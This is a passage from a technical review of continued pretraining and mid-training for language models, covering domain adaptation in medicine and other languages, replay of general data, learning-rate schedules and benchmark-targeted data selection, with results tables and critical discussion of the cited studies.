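A higher average loss does not prove that a model has learned nothing about its domain, and Öncel and colleagues did not test whether their models could answer questions. They plotted the 20 domains with the most extreme changes, out of more than 200, so the results do not show how common the harm is. The results also do not separate the effect of familiarity with the domain from that of restarting the learning rate, since the paper lists only one rate for each model family. They advise comparing the domain with the original corpus before deciding to adapt, which requires access to that corpus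 or a good substitute.

### An early fall in accuracy

Accuracy can also fall while the loss improves. Guo and colleagues adapted OpenLlama-3B to medicine with 50 billion tokens of web text. To choose the pages, they trained a simple word-sequence model on about 6,000 medical entries from Wikipedia and kept the text it predicted best. OpenLlama-3B's average accuracy on four sets of medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting point. Its perplexity on medical Wikipedia entries fell steadily throughout, meaning that it kept getting better at predicting medical text.

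The team saw the same V-shaped curve in law, in a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and when training a small model on new general web text. They call the early fall a stability gap, a term from research on image classifiers. In this account, each parameter update G combines a part that learns the new text with a part that preserves old abilities:

G = α · G_plasticity + (1 − α) · G_stability

At first the model fits the new text poorly, so the plasticity part dominates and the model loses some of its ability to follow instructions. As the new text becomes familiar and the damage starts to raise the loss, the stability part grows and that ability returns. Accuracy on common-sense questions also fell and then recovered, as the account predicts. The evidence from inside the model is weaker. The lowest layers at first changed over 1.35 times as much as the top ones, but the researchers only infer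 from other work that the top layers hold the skills that needed protection.

They proposed three remedies, which they used together:

* Train on a subset of 5 billion tokens for several passes, instead of on 50 billion tokens once.
* Choose the subset that looks most medical to the word-sequence model.
* Keep the mixture of sources used in the original pretraining, replacing only its general web pages (82% of the total) with medical ones. The remainder works as replay.

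The table gives average accuracy on the four medical sets and on three legal ones:

| Method | Training tokens | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 36.2% | 35.5% |
| One pass over domain text | 50 billion | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| The same, replacing 10 billion tokens with replay | 50 billion | 39.5% | 37.6% |
| All three remedies | 20 billion | 40.7% | 39.7% |

Accuracy peaked on the fourth pass. The model overfitted quickly when trained on a subset of 1 billion tokens, and the early drop in accuracy returned with a subset of 10 billion. OpenLlama's pretraining data already included the web corpus that the medical pages came from, so the run probably amounted to over-sampling those pages after pretraining.

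These gains start from a very low base. Three of the four medical tests have four answer choices per question, and the original model scored 25.4–25.6% on them, about the same as random guessing. Even with all three remedies, it reached only 27.8% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing examination.

The learning rate may also have made the remedies look more effective than they were. The paper lists a rate of 0.0003 for the basic training set-up but reports using 0.00003 for the 3B model with the remedies, after the higher rate proved harmful. If the 50-billion-token run used the higher rate, some of its early fall in performance came from that rate. The rate can't explain the whole fall, because the 1.1-billion-parameter model's performance fell too, and 0.0003 was its best rate.

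The three remedies only partly worked on a stronger model, Llama-3-8B. After four passes of training with all three, its perplexity on medical text was much lower, but its average accuracy on the medical questions had dropped slightly. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the data mixture, since they did not know the proportions in Llama 3's original training data.

The advantage appeared only after they fine-tuned each version on the training questions of the benchmarks:

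| Before fine-tuning | MMLU medical | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical text | 82.3% | 75.8% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 69.8% |
| 50 billion medical tokens, one pass | 82.0% | 78.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 70.8% |
| All three remedies | 85.0% | 79.1% | 81.4% | 61.5% | 76.7% |

More than three quarters of the final gain comes from MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. MedQA, which also consists of medical examination questions, gained only 0.4 points. If the model had learned a great deal of medicine, both scores should have risen substantially. Guo and colleagues do not explain the jump on MedMCQA. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, because they describe removing overlapping items only from the data for a later experiment. But the model trained once on all 50 billion tokens, including the selected subset, scored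 just 61.8%, so a leak would have mattered only if the model was trained on the leaked questions repeatedly.

This comparison is fairer than one based on prompts because every version had the same fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the base model scored 47.2% on the medical part of MMLU, while Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 82.0%. Much of that difference probably comes from trouble with the question format rather than missing medical knowledge, so a medical model could appear to improve a lot just by learning the format.

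### Medical models against their own base models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the reported success of medical models comes from unfair comparisons. They compared seven public medical language models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with the exact models they were built from, using 13 sets of multiple-choice medical questions.

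They tuned the prompts separately for each model. For each set of questions, they tried up to 11 formats and 10 groups of worked examples, and kept the combination that was most accurate on separate validation questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons with their base models, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Without worked examples, they won 9.4%. When the team instead chose the prompt that suited the medical model, gave the same prompt to the base model and counted any lead as a win, the medical models won 70.5%.

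Very small differences in a prompt reversed one result. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, gives the example of Clinical-Camel-70B and its base, Llama-2-70B. On one set of questions, the best prompts for the two models had the same instructions and differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer" and in the choice of worked examples. When each model's prompts were tuned separately, Clinical-Camel won on none of the examination sets and lost on 36.4% of them. When both models were given Clinical-Camel's best prompts, it won on 54.5% and lost on none.

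The comparison slightly favors the base models, because when a medical model's developers recommended a format, the team kept it and varied only the worked examples, which gave the base model a wider search. Some medical models also lost because they failed to give a clear answer. When the team forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, the medical models' losses in tests without worked examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, but their wins rose only from 9.0% to 16.9%. Most of those losses became ties, which suggests that poor formatting had mainly hidden cases where a medical model knew as much as its base model, and few where it knew more.

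Several of the ten medical models in the extended study had also trained on conversations or examination questions. The four below had trained on medical papers, and in Meditron's case clinical guidelines, so they are the best test of domain text alone. The table counts wins, ties and losses with three worked examples:

| Medical model | 13 sets of examination-style questions | 3 sets based on clinical notes |
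|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | 0 wins, 9 ties, 4 losses | 1 win, 1 tie, 1 loss |
| Meditron-7B | 0 wins, 3 ties, 10 losses | 1 win, 0 ties, 2 losses |
| BioMistral-7B | 6 wins, 7 ties, 0 losses | 1 win, 0 ties, 2 losses |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | 0 wins, 1 tie, 12 losses | 0 wins, 1 tie, 2 losses |

BioMistral is the only one of the seven original models that won more often than it lost both with and without worked examples. Its advantage disappeared on clinical notes, which are less like its training text because they contain abbreviations, fragments and mistakes that are rare in published papers. Only three sets of clinical notes were tested, but the results across all ten medical models were similar, with 26.7% wins, 16.7% ties and 56.7% losses.

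On clinical notes, with no worked examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B outperformed its base model on seven of eight sets and Med42-v1-70B did so on six, with gains of around 20 points or more on some tasks. Both had trained on conversational data, while their base model had no training in following instructions, so some of the gain may reflect a better understanding of the question rather than of medicine. With worked examples, Clinical-Camel did worse than the base model on two of the three sets, although Med42-v1 still did better on two.

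Continued training on medical text gave a small advantage on examination questions after fine-tuning. When both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the same questions, with settings chosen separately for each, the medical model was 1.6 percentage points more accurate on average and never significantly worse. The same procedure gave no consistent advantage on clinical notes, which are the documents a hospital would want the models to read.

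Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had already learned most of what the medical text contained. Many public pretraining corpora include papers from PubMed, the main source of training text for almost all of the medical models. Öncel and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their models' average loss did not improve with further training on text similar to what they had already learned. The argument is weaker for a hospital's private records or for a language with little text online, neither of which the medical comparison covered.

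### Results in German and Portuguese

Text in other languages has given more encouraging results. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Malaquias Junior and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. For the same amount of computation, the adapted models beat the general ones at every size, and the advantage grew with size. The comparison used perplexity on multiple-choice questions, not accuracy.

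Doll and colleagues measured both knowledge and style in German medicine. They trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens from medical web pages. To preserve the models' ability to follow instructions, they merged each adapted model with its original by setting each parameter to a value between the two. They tested 18 checkpoints of each model on German medical questions, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the adapted or original model gave the better free-text answer to 216 prompts.

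The judged quality of the answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, while factual quality kept improving until the end. The difference in speed between judged quality and accuracy is uncertain, because only six models had usable curves for both and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). But the models' choice of words, which can be measured without a judge, also settled early, after a median of 1.9 billion tokens.

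A developer who judged these models by their free-text answers would therefore probably stop training too soon or mistake a medical tone for medical knowledge. Comparing each checkpoint with its own original avoids one of the faults that Jeong and colleagues criticised. However, the multiple-choice test used one worked example, and Doll and colleagues do not describe tuning the prompt separately for each model, so part of the accuracy gain could still come from the prompt.

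The eight models were also tested on 180 German items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Most of the items were machine translations. Only two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B, scored higher than their original versions. Those two had also made the clearest gains on the multiple-choice questions.

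## Mixing general data with domain data late in training

Guo and colleagues' training run on medical text did better when general text replaced a fifth of its tokens. A developer can mix general and domain data at the end of the main training run, called mid-training, or in an added run that adapts a finished model. In both cases, the general text acts as replay.

### What happens at the end of a run

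In mid-training, the developer gives specialised data a larger share of the mixture near the end of the run and lowers the learning rate to zero or near zero. The specialised data may be mathematics, code or documents about how an AI system should behave.

Many developers use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and then falls sharply over roughly the last tenth. At a high rate, the parameters move a long way, but each step overshoots. As the rate falls, the overshooting shrinks, so the loss drops quickly. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run.

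Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give a formula that helps explain why data placed late has a large effect. Because of weight decay in AdamW, the usual optimiser, the effect of old updates fades. The weight of step i's update in the final parameters is:

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

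Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the weight decay and T is the last step. In a hypothetical run of 10,000 steps, ηλ is 0.001 until step 9,000 and then falls linearly to zero. The update at step 5,000 has a weight of about 0.00001, because thousands of later steps have shrunk it. At step 9,000 the weight is about 0.0006, roughly 55 times as large. At step 9,990 it is about 0.00001 again, because the learning rate is almost zero. Valuable data is therefore best placed late in the run, but before the learning rate has fallen too far.

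Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, placing 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run each time. They predicted the best position by running a finished model over its own training batches, in order, and finding where its loss was lowest. The prediction was right for all three learning-rate schedules they tried. In one schedule, the learning rate fell a hundredfold after 70% of the run, and the best position came before that drop, even though the training loss fell fastest after it. They measured loss on held-out code-heavy text, so the experiment did not test whether the models could write better programs.

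### Early tests of late up-sampling

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tried adding training questions from two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, at the end of a training run. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K's held-out validation questions and by 6.4% on MATH's, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta then left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the final stage for its released models so that it could measure how well they handled unfamiliar tasks.

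Meta's explanation was that the large model could already reason well enough without such examples. Bergsma and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the model had almost no chance to learn from them. Its final stage lasted only 40 million tokens, or about three steps at 16 million tokens per step, and the learning rate fell from 1% of its peak to zero during that stage. This explanation assumes that Meta's test used the same short stage as the final run, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* implies but does not state. If it did, the result is poor evidence that large models gain nothing from such data.

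Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, tested a broader change of mixture. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. For the last part of the run they dropped the largest, least filtered set of web pages and raised the shares of code and specialised sources to 35% each. The remaining 30% was better-filtered web text, which they kept to avoid too abrupt a change. They varied how long this last part was:

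| Share of the run with the new mixture | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | Average of all test categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 35.4 |
| 5% | 40.2 | 17.0 | 18.5 | 37.6 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| 20% | 42.6 | 23.0 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 38.9 |

Mathematics and programming scores kept improving as the new mixture took up more of the run, but MMLU peaked when the mixture's share was 10%, and the overall average peaked at 20%. These are related tests, and the gains required no extra computation. Only the language understanding category declined, by about a point.

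The team then repeated the 10% run without the mathematical datasets. GSM8K fell to 11.4, below its score with no late change to the data. The team took this as evidence that those datasets had supplied most of the model's mathematical ability. But MMLU also fell, to 29.7, and reading comprehension fell from 43.4 to 26.5. A lack of mathematics is unlikely to explain the drop in reading comprehension. The mathematical datasets may also have taught the model how to handle questions and answers, or this single run may have gone badly.

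Developers also use short runs late in training to evaluate new datasets with little compute. Meta took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, with the new dataset making up 30% of the mixture.

Up-sampling can also happen before the end of training. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best web pages in Olmo 3's main run, using a separate repetition curve for each of 24 topics. In their example, they discard the worst 40% of pages. They found that repeating only the best pages worked better when data was limited.

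### Replay when target data is scarce

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang asked whether general text could improve performance on the target domain as well as prevent forgetting. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million unique tokens from the target domain. The general text was C4, and the target datasets were FineMath (mathematical web pages), StarCoder (code) and Flan (instructions with answers).

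They tested replay in two settings. For fine-tuning, they pretrained on C4 and then began a second stage with a new learning-rate schedule. For mid-training, they used a single warmup-stable-decay schedule for the whole run. When they added C4 to the second stage, they shortened the first to keep the total number of steps the same. They could repeat the target data up to 64 times in fine-tuning and 32 times in mid-training before the models overfitted.

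The results are in terms of data efficiency, which converts a change in loss into an equivalent amount of target data. Kotha and Liang first trained reference models with 4 to 64 million target tokens, D, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(D) = aDᵇ + c

For any other training method, they found the D at which this curve reached the same loss. Suppose that a method without replay matches the reference at 10 million tokens and the same method with replay matches it at 15 million. Replay is then 1.5 times as data-efficient, so a developer without replay would need about 1.5 times as much target data for the same loss. The gains over each setting's own baseline were:

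| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Mid-training with replay and some target data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 times | 2.06 times | 4.80 times |
| FineMath | 1.49 times | 1.85 times | 2.49 times |
| StarCoder | 1.09 times | 1.53 times | 1.53 times |

The caption of the paper's opening figure reports the gains of 1.87 and 2.06 for FineMath, but both results sections report them for Flan. The discussion section supports Flan for the mid-training gain of 2.06. It says replay accounts for 46.0% of the full Flan gain on a logarithmic scale, which matches log 2.06 divided by log 4.80.

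All of these gains were measured as held-out loss on text from the target dataset, because models this small score no better than chance on most accuracy tests. Adding some of the target data earlier helped further with Flan and FineMath but not with code. In the music experiments described earlier, replay also did not replace early exposure.

The learning-rate schedule mattered more than replay. On FineMath, lowering the rate only over the last 10% of the run was 28 times as data-efficient as lowering it throughout. Even without replay, mid-training was 2.8 times as efficient as fine-tuning for Flan, 6.4 times for FineMath and 9.9 times for StarCoder. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release a copy of each model saved before the learning rate's final drop, because it would be easier to adapt than the finished model.

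### Why moving away from the target can help

Adding general text need not raise the target loss, even though it makes the training mixture less like the test data. According to the earlier bound for training on source and target data together, general text adds some bias but reduces the noise that comes from a small target sample.

Kotha and Liang illustrate this with linear regression in 400 dimensions, where the general task and the target task have similar but not identical solutions. The learner first fits the general data, then corrects that fit using a few noisy target examples. With fewer than 400 examples, it can fit the noise exactly and do worse than a random guess. Mixing general examples into the correction step keeps the solution closer to the original fit and lowers the error.

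A penalty on large corrections worked even better than replay in this regression, but weight decay, its usual counterpart in language models, had only a small and noisy effect in the experiments. The regression is therefore at best part of the explanation. The training loss also jumped during the first steps of fine-tuning. Replay may help by making the change of data less abrupt or by giving the model more steps to recover, but the experiments did not show whether the jump does lasting harm.

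Replay helped most when the model had seen no target data in the first stage. When three quarters of the code went into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes raised the loss. The benefit persisted in models up to four times as large.

### Web navigation and Basque

The researchers then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, which are large enough for them to measure accuracy. Meta has not released Llama's training data, so the researchers used similar public data for replay.

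For web navigation, they trained on human demonstrations from the WebLINX dataset. Accuracy was 32.9% without replay and rose by up to 4.5% when they mixed in general instructions and conversations. This worked better than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset, so the gain did not come from extra practice at the task. The held-out test items came from the same source as the demonstrations, and the scoring compared the model's actions with recorded ones, so the experiment did not test the model on live websites.

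They trained a model on 200 million tokens of Basque text and tested it on a professional Basque translation of COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. Replay raised accuracy by up to 2%. COPA is a related test because its questions are separate from the training text, so this result is better evidence that the benefit extends beyond the training source.

Both figures are the best results among several amounts of replay, so they are somewhat optimistic. Replay also took more computation here, because the general text was added to a fixed amount of target data. At 50% replay, for example, training takes twice as many steps.

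### Whether replay helps depends on the learning rate

When the total amount of training is fixed, adding general text to the last stage means the target data has to start earlier, while the learning rate is higher. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examines this side effect in more than 250 runs.

The main experiments used a model with 630 million parameters, pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then trained on another 21 billion. In that last part, 10%, 25% or about 48% of the tokens came from FineMath. The model saw each FineMath token at most once, so repetition could not affect the result. The researchers placed the same number of mathematical tokens either in a block at the very end or earlier, mixed with web text, and compared three learning-rate schedules:

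| Learning rate during the last 21 billion tokens | Placement with the lowest loss on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Falls from start to finish | Earlier, mixed with web text |
| Stays constant | At the end, without web text |
| Starts to fall when the mathematics begins | At the end, without web text |

Kotha and Liang's result holds under the first schedule but reverses under the other two. When the learning rate falls throughout training, a block of mathematics at the end gets only the smallest updates, so replay helps by moving the mathematics earlier. When the rate is still high as the mathematics begins, moving it earlier only gives the model more time to forget it. Replay still protected general ability, since loss on web text was lower with replay under both the falling and the constant rate.

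The best results came from keeping the learning rate high for some time after mathematics data was added and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best decay lasted for 10% to 40% of the period that contained target data. This also held for a mixture-of-experts model and with code in place of mathematics. The researchers measured loss on the target text and did not test whether the models solved more problems.

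The learning rate schedule may explain part of Kotha and Liang's mid-training gain. Their runs lasted about 1,024 steps, and the learning rate fell over the last 102. Without replay of general data, 32 passes over the target data filled only the last 32 steps, when the rate was below a third of its peak. With 75% replay, the same target data was spread over the last 128 steps, some of them at the full rate. The schedule doesn't explain their fine-tuning gains, because fine-tuning had its own schedule, which lengthened when they added general text. Those gains are smaller, but they are better evidence that replay itself lowers the target loss.

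In a smaller comparison, benchmark scores also depended on the learning-rate schedule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs of a small language model, using either a cosine or a warmup-stable-decay schedule, with or without more curated data in the last 10% of training. The best average score, 38.1, came from using the curated data with the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which lowers the learning rate sharply near the end. With the cosine schedule, the same data slightly lowered the score. The developers suspect that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

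A sudden drop in training loss when the mixture changes does not prove that the model has improved. *MiniLingua* (2025) trained a small model for European languages and raised the share of high-quality data to 30% for the last tenth of the run. The training loss fell sharply, which the paper attributes to high-quality text being easier to predict. A fair comparison needs the same test for every mixture.

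### Mixtures compared with domain text alone

Liu and colleagues compared mid-training with continued pretraining on domain text alone. They trained models with 70 million to a billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly from C4, with or without specialised data later in the run. They then fine-tuned each model on a small dataset and measured its held-out loss on that dataset and on C4.

For the billion-parameter model, a mixture with 20% code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python code from 2.17 to 1.89, and a mixture with 12% mathematics lowered it on GSM8K from 0.94 to 0.85. Specialised data hardly helped with an unrelated target, and no mixture made much difference to science questions or general instructions. The gain tended to be larger when the mixture's word frequencies were closer to the target's than C4's were, with a correlation of 0.87 for the smallest models. Code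 and mathematics gained most because C4 contains little text like them.

The mathematics result is better evidence of performance on GSM8K than of general mathematical skill, because the mixture included MathInstruct, the collection that Gangavarapu and colleagues used. Some of MathInstruct's problems come from the same distribution as GSM8K.

The comparison with domain text alone used the two smaller sizes:

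| Model and fine-tuning target | No specialised data | Mixture | Domain text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, Python | 2.656 | 2.504 | 2.530 |
| 70M, GSM8K | 1.384 | 1.339 | 1.383 |
| 160M, Python | 2.314 | 2.134 | 2.219 |
| 160M, GSM8K | 1.163 | 1.114 | 1.159 |

The mixture gave the lowest loss every time and led to less forgetting than domain text alone. After fine-tuning on Python, for example, the 160-million-parameter model had a loss on C4 of 5.08 with the mixture, 5.37 with code alone and 5.25 with no specialised data.

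Part of the code mixture's advantage may come from timing. The mixture began after 12.6 billion tokens, when the learning rate was near its peak, while training on code alone began after 83 billion, when the cosine schedule had already lowered the rate considerably. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this earlier start from the benefit of keeping general text. The amount of code does not explain the advantage, because the mixture supplied about 23 billion tokens of code and the code-only run about 45 billion.

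A theoretical argument in the same paper suggests why a better starting point should reduce forgetting. Let J be the loss on the fine-tuning data. Over a whole fine-tuning run:

rise in general loss ≤ −η Σ (g_general · g_target) + Kη(J_start − J_best)

Here η is the learning rate, and K measures how sharply the general loss curves. The vectors g_general and g_target point in the directions in which the two losses rise fastest, and the sum runs over all the steps. Learning the target also lowers the general loss if the vectors point the same way, but the first term becomes positive if they conflict. The second term grows with the difference between the loss at the start of fine-tuning, J_start, and the lowest possible loss, J_best. Mid-training reduces this term by lowering J_start. The inequality does not guarantee less forgetting, because mid-training can also change the first term.

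### When to start and how much to add

Liu and colleagues also varied when they introduced code, from 12 to 105 billion tokens into the run, and its share of the mixture, from 10% to 80%. Starting early with 80% code gave the lowest held-out loss on Python after fine-tuning. When they started at 105 billion tokens, 80% code was much worse than 10%.

Using a larger share of code did not make up for adding it later. The loss rose as the mixture changed from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens to 20% at 63 billion and 30% at 84 billion, even though the two later mixtures contained about 50% more code in total than the first. The team suggests that a model becomes less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. The falling learning rate is a simpler possible cause, but the experiments did not vary it separately. They also did not measure accuracy or use a separately built programming test.

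### Larger models and separate tests

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested mid-training on seven finished base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They trained each model further on about 27 billion tokens of general web text, conversations, and material on mathematics, code and science, much of it worked solutions. They measured accuracy on separately built benchmarks, so their results concern tests related to the training data.

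For IBM's Granite-3.3 model, with 8 billion parameters, they added the subjects one at a time while keeping the total number of tokens constant:

| Mid-training mixture | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 2.1 | 22.6 |
| Mathematics | 36.4 | 2.8 | 17.3 |
| Mathematics and code | 45.0 | 10.7 | 19.0 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 48.8 | 10.6 | 29.1 |

Mathematical data did almost nothing for programming and lowered the science score. Adding code and science raised the mathematics score further, even though they took up part of the same budget. The full mixture gave these results across the seven models:

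| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 9.0 → 48.8 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 | 66.2 → 66.5 |
| Granite-4 Micro 3B | 26.3 → 43.0 | 1.3 → 8.6 | 21.6 → 34.3 | 66.0 → 62.9 |
| Granite-4-H Micro 3B | 13.3 → 46.6 | 0.7 → 11.8 | 20.9 → 32.7 | 64.5 → 64.2 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 18.0 → 39.5 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 | 71.4 → 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 | 60.9 → 60.0 |
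| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 | 62.8 → 65.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 9.5 → 47.0 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 | 75.0 → 69.5 |

All seven models improved greatly in mathematics and less in code. Three showed no real gain on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four answer choices per question, where guessing would score about 25%. Nemotron-H's original score of 4.2% is far below that, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the gains from near zero in mathematics probably also reflect learning to write out a solution and finish with an answer. Granite-3.3's rise from 56.3% to 74.2% on GSM8K gives a more cautious estimate, because the model could already answer more than half of the questions.

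The general average hides some losses because GSM8K is one of its six tests. Granite-3.3 fell from 83.5 to 78.1 on HellaSwag, from 80.4 to 74.9 on Winogrande (another common-sense test) and from 52.2 to 47.0 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Its average on the five tests other than GSM8K fell from 68.1 to 64.9, so the web text in the mixture did not fully preserve the model's earlier abilities.

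Performance on long documents fell most. The mid-training texts were at most about 8,000 tokens long, and after training on the mathematics and code mixture, Granite-3.3's score for finding information in 128,000-token inputs fell from 59.1 to 6.5. Runwal and colleagues recovered much of the loss, raising the score to 42.2, by taking a weighted average of the new parameters (85%) and the original ones (15%) and then training briefly on long texts.

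The gains from more mid-training soon tapered off. For the 3-billion-parameter Granite-4 Micro, mid-training on 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code raised the mathematics score from 26.3 to 40.2. Tripling the budget added only about two more points, and the code score fell from 9.6 to 7.6.

Mid-training also affected how much the models gained from later reinforcement learning. When four models received reinforcement learning without mid-training, three stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. After mid-training, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised the average over six mathematics, code and science tests to between 29 and 42, from under 12 for the original models. Including science in mid-training raised GPQA-Diamond scores after reinforcement learning by 17 to 28 points, while changing the mixture of reinforcement-learning questions moved the average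 by less than 2 points.

Two of the models were also tested on AIME 2026, which appeared after all training had finished, and their scores rose as reinforcement learning went on. The training data could not have contained those problems, so at least the later gains in mathematics did not come from leaked answers. But no control model was trained on 27 billion tokens of domain data alone, so the comparisons do not show how much the general text contributed. The tests also present mathematics and programming as problems to solve, much as the training data does, and none measures whether the skills carry over to a very different setting.

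## Choosing pretraining data that resembles the benchmarks

Developers usually choose mid-training data by subject, such as mathematics or code. They can also choose it document by document, keeping the web pages that most resemble the questions on particular benchmarks. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested this second approach at Apple, applying a method they call benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) to all of pretraining.

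### How the ranking works

BETR has four steps:

1. Convert each benchmark training example (a question with its answer) and each of 10 million sampled web documents into a vector, so that texts with similar content lie close together.
2. For each benchmark example, rank the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is its best rank for any example.
3. Train a simple, fast text classifier to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest.
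4. Run the classifier over the whole pool of documents and keep those with the highest scores, up to 10% of the pool's tokens.

Suppose a page about clearing a blocked drain ranks 40th for a question about plumbing and three-millionth for a question about planets. Its score is its best rank, 40, so it beats a page that ranks 5,000th for both. With more than 14,000 benchmark examples, a page had to be among the 200 or so closest to at least one of them to reach the top 10%. These pages were still rarely close copies of a question. Their cosine similarity to the matching example was only about 0.5, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

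Rewarding pages for closely matching one example gave an average accuracy of 62.2% on the targeted benchmarks, compared with 58.2% for rewarding average similarity to all the examples. Averaging probably favours pages that are slightly similar to all the examples over, say, a page about drains, which helps with a few questions but is irrelevant to most.

The team also tried the more obvious method of training a classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. This classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but training on the data it chose gave an accuracy of only 59.7%. BETR's own classifier was right 75.6% of the time, and training on the data it chose gave 62.3%. Questions are easy to recognise by their form, so a classifier can separate them from web pages without learning which pages would help to answer them.

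### New documents instead of extra copies

If BETR keeps the top tenth of the pool and the length of the run is fixed, the kept documents take up ten times as much of the training data and the rest are removed. This in effect gives every document an importance weight of 10 or 0. Unlike over-sampling by repetition, BETR fills the extra space with different documents from the top tenth.

This requires a very large pool. The team used two pools, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. DCLM-RefinedWeb has 24 trillion tokens of web text. Its top tenth is 2.4 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 1.4 trillion without a second pass, although the pool contains many near-duplicates. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens. Its top tenth is 630 billion, so a run of the same length takes a little over two passes.

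Like any reweighting, BETR cannot supply pages that the pool lacks. It also discards pages that would have helped with other tasks.

### Gains on the targeted benchmarks

The team trained more than 500 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and fitted curves that predict accuracy from the amount of computation. They used two separate groups of benchmarks, each of which could serve as the target or as the test:

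* **Core** has ten common benchmarks. They include MMLU and HellaSwag, ARC-Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and TriviaQA (quiz questions).
* **Noncore** has 39 others, including law-school admission questions, reading comprehension, logic puzzles and arithmetic.

The main comparison was with DCLM-Baseline, a filter whose classifier was trained on online explanations and on instructions with answers. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting Core matched DCLM-Baseline's Core accuracy with 1.8 times less computation. On Nemotron-CC, it used 2.5 times less computation than DCLM-Baseline and 2.8 times less than that pool's own high-quality subset. On both pools, it used 4.7 times less than unfiltered text.

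The reduction in computation varied widely between benchmarks. On Nemotron-CC, selection cut the computation needed by a factor of 10.4 for ARC-Easy and 1.8 for WinoGrande, compared with unfiltered text. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, as with school science, and less well when a skill draws on all kinds of ordinary text.

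### The ranking reverses on other benchmarks

The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives their average accuracy on both groups of benchmarks:

| Training data | DCLM-RefinedWeb: Core | DCLM-RefinedWeb: Noncore | Nemotron-CC: Core | Nemotron-CC: Noncore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
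| BETR, targeting Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR, targeting Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

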